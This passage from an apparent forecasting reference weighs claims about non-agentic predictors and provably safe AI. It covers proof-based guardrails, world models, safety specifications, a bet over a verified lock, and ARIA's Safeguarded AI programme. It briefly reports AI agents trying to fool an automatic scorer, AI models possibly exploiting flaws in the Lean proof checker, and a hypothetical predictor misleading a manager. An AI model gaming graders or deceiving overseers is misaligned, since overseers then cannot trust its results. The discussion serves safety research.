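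The score also depends on whether "non-agentic" describes the model alone or the whole system. Suppose a predictor meets all four conditions and shows its plans to a warehouse manager. If it misleads the manager, that counts against the claim that non-agentic systems are safer. Suppose the owner then writes a program that sends the plans straight to the robots, and a robot injures somebody. The whole system is now an agent, so the injury doesn't count against that claim, but it does count against the claim that a predictor without goals would make the agents built around it safe.

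### Four statements to score later

The statements and probabilities below are this reference's own proposals. "Non-agentic" has the meaning defined above, and ties count as false.

1. *Construction.* By 31 December 2027, LawZero will publish test results for a predictor with at least one billion parameters that it trained on data separating claims from facts. *Probability: 0.6.*
2. *Safety.* In the first study published by 31 December 2028 that compares such a predictor with an ordinary chatbot of the same size, the predictor will change its answers less when users say which answer they are hoping for. The two must score within two percentage points of each other on the same factual questions. If nobody publishes such a study, the statement is void. *Probability: 0.8.*
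3. *Competitiveness.* By 31 December 2028, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will confirm in a published document that it uses a non-agentic predictor, either made by LawZero or trained by its published method, to block dangerous actions by agents it sells. *Probability: 0.05.*
4. *Staying non-agentic.* Within a year of LawZero first giving the public access to a Scientist AI predictor, somebody will publish a working system that acts on its answers without asking a person to approve each action. If LawZero gives no such access by 31 December 2028, the statement is void. *Probability: 0.9.*

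## Scoring the bet on formal methods

LawZero's proposed guardrail would estimate how likely an agent's action is to cause harm. Bengio has also backed a stricter idea, in which an AI may act only if someone has proved that it will stay within agreed limits, or at least that the chance of harm is low.

### Two versions of the claim

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the bolder version of the claim. They reason that even a superhuman AI can't prove a false statement or do something that is provably impossible. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, and one checker they cite is only 300 lines long. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program along with a proof that the program meets their requirements, and run it only if the proof passes. Special hardware would block any program without a valid proof.

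AI would discover the methods, write the code and find the proofs, while people, with AI's help, would decide what requirements the code must meet. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished programs will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. A neural network would help design the system, but the program that acts would be more like an old-fashioned one.

The paper's title calls proving systems safe "the only path to controllable AGI", whereas the text calls it the only hope for a "guaranteed solution". Only a proof can give a mathematical guarantee, so the claim in the text is almost true by definition. The title's claim is the one worth scoring, because it would be false if people controlled an AGI for decades without proofs.

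*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader and more cautious claim. Its 17 authors, who include Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro, would accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. They allow the AI to be a neural network and grant that there may be other routes to a guarantee.

They compare provably safe AI with AI that developers have only tested, partly by trying to make it misbehave. They liken the tested AI to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The 2023 paper predicts that provably safe AI will become feasible "soon", and the 2024 paper calls it plausible, but neither word is a probability.

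### A proof that a program can add

In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example in which a neural network had learned to add, but nobody could see what method it used. Software then analyzed the network and produced a Python program that does the same thing. The researchers put the program into Dafny, a language for writing programs with proofs, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those that were not in the network's training data.

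The method that children learn at school illustrates how one proof can cover infinitely many sums. A program adds one column at a time, starting from the right, and carries a 1 when necessary. After *k* columns, this equation should hold:

digits written so far + carry × 10ᵏ = sum of the last *k* digits of each number

To add 57 + 68, the program first writes 5 and carries 1, which stands for 10, and 5 + 10 = 7 + 8. After the second column it has written 25 and carries 1, which now stands for 100, and 25 + 100 = 57 + 68. Each time, the number written plus the value of the carry equals the sum of the columns added so far. Before the program starts, both sides of this equation are zero. In each column, the program adds the two digits and the carry, writes the last digit of the result and carries the rest, so if the equation holds after one column, it also holds after the next, however long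 the numbers are.

Testing could never establish this, because there is always a longer sum to try. But the proof still assumes that Dafny works properly, that the Dafny version matches the Python program, and that the computer carries out its instructions. The proof also covers only the program, so the original network may still get some sums wrong. And if a shop assistant types in the wrong price, the total will be wrong even though the program adds correctly.

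### The three parts of a guarantee

A program that adds needs hardly any description of the outside world, but a system that acts needs one. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

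Imagine a warehouse robot that drives at 2 metres per second. According to its world model, the robot notices anyone within 3 metres, starts to brake half a second later, and then loses 2 metres per second of speed every second. People stand still. The specification forbids the robot to drive into anyone. The verifier calculates the stopping distance:

2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 2 metres

The robot stops a metre short of the person, so it meets the specification.

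Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety each way would provide if it worked. The table gives a low-ranked, a medium-ranked and a high-ranked example for each part.

| Part | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics |
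| Specification | People judge safety by intuition | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Software that keeps searching for inputs that cause failures | A proof, or a proven limit on the chance of failure |

### How an accident can leave the proof intact

Suppose somebody spills water in the warehouse, and the robot slows by only half a metre per second every second on the wet floor. It needs 5 metres to stop, and hits a worker. The proof is still valid, because it only covers the faster braking described in the world model. In another warehouse, the robot stops in time, but a box slides off it and breaks somebody's foot. That proof is valid too, because the specification only forbade driving into people.

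A supporter can blame the first accident on the world model and the second on the specification. After a thousand accidents, the supporter could still truthfully say that verification had never failed, even though the warehouses were unsafe.

Still, it helps to know where the fault is. Once engineers know that the model assumed a dry floor, they can add wet floors, reduce the speed and run the verifier again for every robot of that type. They might take much longer to find out why a neural network that had passed its tests failed to stop. An inspector could also have read the assumption before the accident and objected to it. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly write that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit".

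Three observations would still count against the approach:

- *Broken promises.* If the makers of a verified robot promise at most one injury per million hours, the scorer should treat this as a forecast about real warehouses. Twelve injuries in three million hours would have a probability of less than one in ten thousand if the promise were true, so it would be false whatever caused the injuries.
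- *Unwritten assumptions.* Investigators can compare each accident with the assumptions that the developers wrote down beforehand. If most accidents involve something that nobody had written down, the approach has not made the important assumptions explicit.
- *No advantage.* Verified robots may injure as many people as tested robots that do the same amount of work.

### What critics say about the world and the specification

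The main objection predates the bet. In a passage from 1993 that MIRI quotes, the researcher John Fox wrote that such guarantees are only as good as "the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and possible hazards". In a closed system, a designer can in principle know everything that affects performance, but Fox argued that all real systems are more or less open, so unpredictable events will occur. He wrote this 30 years before the proponents of provably safe AI made their case, so asking how they deal with it doesn't require hindsight.

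In 2024 a critic on LessWrong cited the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to look for design errors in a computer system that helped it land, but they had not proved that the rover would land safely. According to an analysis the critic cited, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so flawless code would still leave about four-fifths of the risk.

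Biology is much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is fairly easy to specify because the machine can compare each order with a list. They also suggest a system that would reject any sequence people could use to cause harm. Its world model would have to include what an unfamiliar sequence might do in a human body. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says this is asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

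Another reader on LessWrong distinguished between protecting a program and protecting the world from it. A programmer may be able to prove that nobody can hijack a program, because the proof concerns the program's own behaviour. But to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database, the programmer would need a model of every database the program might contact.

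Proponents have several answers. One is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most *ε*, a proven property should hold for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at one in 10,000, the guarantee is 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000, which a robot making one decision per second would reach in less than three hours. This decline is a good reason to want a monitor that detects when the world stops matching the model and a simple backup system that can then take over safely, both of which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

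They also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This argument is clever but doesn't quite work, because an attacker only needs to understand the world well enough for one plan to succeed, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. The AI's own model of the world might also be as unreadable as the rest of the network.

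Omohundro's answer is to design systems that are easy to verify. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) summarises the strategy, and in the discussion Omohundro used an example to explain why complicated systems are difficult to verify. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but a simple checker that treats the two *x*'s as unrelated can only establish that the result is between −1 and 1. In a large neural network, such errors can grow until the limits are too wide to be useful. Omohundro would use better methods where possible, but would also make the network write a simple program with a proof. He wrote that an AI that can't do this "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

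This makes the verifier's job much easier, but it may be expensive. Another participant thought a company following this rule for every potentially dangerous use would be hopelessly uncompetitive. If so, the safety claim could be right and the cost claim wrong.

A commenter with experience in cryptography raised a different worry about Goldhaber and Omohundro's post. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers often prove that a design is secure, then discover that the proof is wrong or used the wrong definition of security, and "safe" is harder to define than "secure". Omohundro replied that the most urgent task is to protect things like banking and voting from known types of attack. The commenter objected that this is far less ambitious than making superhuman AI safe, and Omohundro answered that the low ambition was only for the initial stage. A scorer should therefore record these as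 two claims, because a secure voting machine would support the claim about known attacks but be little evidence that formal methods can make superhuman AI safe.

### A bet about a lock

One of the projects in Goldhaber and Omohundro's post was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds supports research on verification, but had declined to be an author of the 2024 paper because he disagreed with many of its central claims. He offered to bet that nobody would try to build the lock, or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber accepted, and they agreed on these terms:

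- Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a verified design whose proof rules out mechanical picking and made at least three locks to that design.
- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anybody made the locks, or if no expert seriously tries to pick one, each man gives half his stake to charity.
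- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts may study it in advance.
- A named arbiter from the team that runs LessWrong settles any dispute.

Goldhaber staked 1,000 dollars against 10,000. Leaving aside the charity clause, he would break even on average with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9 per cent. The stakes suggest that he thought his chances were better than this and that Hatfield-Dodds thought they were worse, but they don't show either man's exact probability. To calculate Brier scores, a scorer would have to ask each man for his.

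The bet is still a much better test than most claims about AI architectures get. It has deadlines, a physical object, a rule for unclear outcomes and an arbiter. It also tests all three parts of a guarantee at once. The weakest term is "picked". One reader asked whether an odd custom-built device would count. Another replied that any definition would have unexpected holes, and that finding a good one was a large part of the challenge. They left the question to the arbiter, which is sensible for a bet, but a proof would need a definition of "picked".

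In a later comment, Goldhaber wrote that his probability had fallen below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project to start in the previous six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed things up. The first deadline is 31 December 2026.

If nobody builds the lock, Hatfield-Dodds will deserve his money, but we will not have learned whether a verified lock is harder to pick than an ordinary one. He had offered to discuss making the bet conditional on somebody registering an attempt. With that condition, the bet would be void if nobody tried, and we would learn more from a result about whether the idea works.

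Omohundro declined to bet. He said he was claiming that the projects *should* happen, not that they will, although he saw no huge barriers to them. That is an investment claim, so his credit for foresight should not depend on whether anyone takes his advice.

### What ARIA changed, and why

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

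In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained why he had cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for this work. Ordinary leading models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the 18 million pounds to tools that such models could use.

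ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that Nora Ammann has since become director and that the previous director remains an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will now try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

AI's ability to write proofs has improved faster than the programme's designers expected, which makes the cost claim more plausible. The success claim looks weaker because the programme no longer counts on governments to insist on gatekeepers. Neither change is much evidence about whether verified AI would be safer. ARIA has kept the original plan online and explained its reasons for changing it, so a scorer can grade both plans without relying on memory.

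Cybersecurity also needs only a relatively simple world model, since a program's behaviour depends mostly on its code. There is a good precedent in an earlier American project, where verified software resisted sustained attacks by experts, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for systems such as power grids. If it works, it will be strong evidence for verified firewalls but much weaker evidence that formal methods can control an AGI that talks to people.

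Ammann acknowledges that difficulties remain. As AI takes over the proofs, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to check carefully. For subjects such as epidemics and the climate, the programme may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than that it is correct. Outsiders also need a way to know that a proof applies to the system in front of them. The critic who wrote about the Mars rover had raised the same problem in 2024.

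### What cheap proofs can tell us

AI can now write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) invites people to use their AI agents to raise the level of security proved in Lean for a cryptographic problem. *Who Watches the Watchers* discusses software that ten agents built on their own in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical manuscripts with Lean proofs.

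All this is evidence about the verifier. Pure mathematics needs no world model, and the specification is the theorem statement, though someone still has to check that the Lean version means the same as the English one. The cryptographic problem is nearly as self-contained. The agents' software comes closest to ordinary engineering, because people will run it on real computers, which have faults of their own.

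ARIA hopes that proof checkers will also make better graders for AI in training, because a proof has to cover every case, whereas a program can cheat to pass a set of tests. Better graders would be valuable after July, when OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool an automatic scorer. But an AI might look for flaws in the proof checker. In *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug*, two colleagues make a bet about such flaws in Lean. One expects AI models to find cheats that would get past a quick review by an expert. The other broadly agrees, but thinks Lean is a harder target.

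Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that people might soon routinely use AI to prove things about programs far faster than was then possible. They gave no probability, but they deserve some credit. Suppose the proofs of 2026 had a 0.9 probability of appearing if AI is going to make verification easy, and 0.2 if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of 4.5 would raise an observer's confidence in easy verification from 50 to 82 per cent.

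The same proofs are very weak evidence about whether anyone can model the world well enough, and a thousand more theorems would add little. The probability of seeing these proofs might be 0.95 if somebody can and 0.9 if nobody can, which would raise the observer's confidence from 50 to only 51 per cent.

The safety claim cannot yet be scored for advanced AI, because nobody has built a verified general system and compared it with an equally capable one that developers had only tested. The evidence for smaller pieces of software is encouraging.

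### Four statements to score later

These statements and their probabilities are this reference's own proposals. They are ordered from the part of the bet with the best evidence to the part with the least.

1. *Proofs about programs.* By 31 December 2027, somebody will publish a program of at least 100,000 lines with a machine-checked proof that it meets a full specification of its behaviour, and will state that AI wrote at least nine-tenths of the proof. *Probability: 0.5.*
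2. *Software under attack.* In the first published test of a verified firewall funded by Safeguarded AI, outside experts will fail to break any property that its proof covers. If nobody publishes such a test by 30 June 2028, the statement is void. *Probability: 0.85.*
3. *A physical object.* Hatfield-Dodds will win the bet about the lock. A result that sends the stakes to charity makes this false. If neither man nor the arbiter has announced a result by 31 March 2028, the statement is void. *Probability: 0.97.*
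4. *Biology.* By 31 December 2028, a company will sell a DNA synthesiser with a published, machine-checked proof that any sequence it agrees to make has less than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful to people. A proof that it rejects everything on a fixed list does not count. *Probability: 0.01.*
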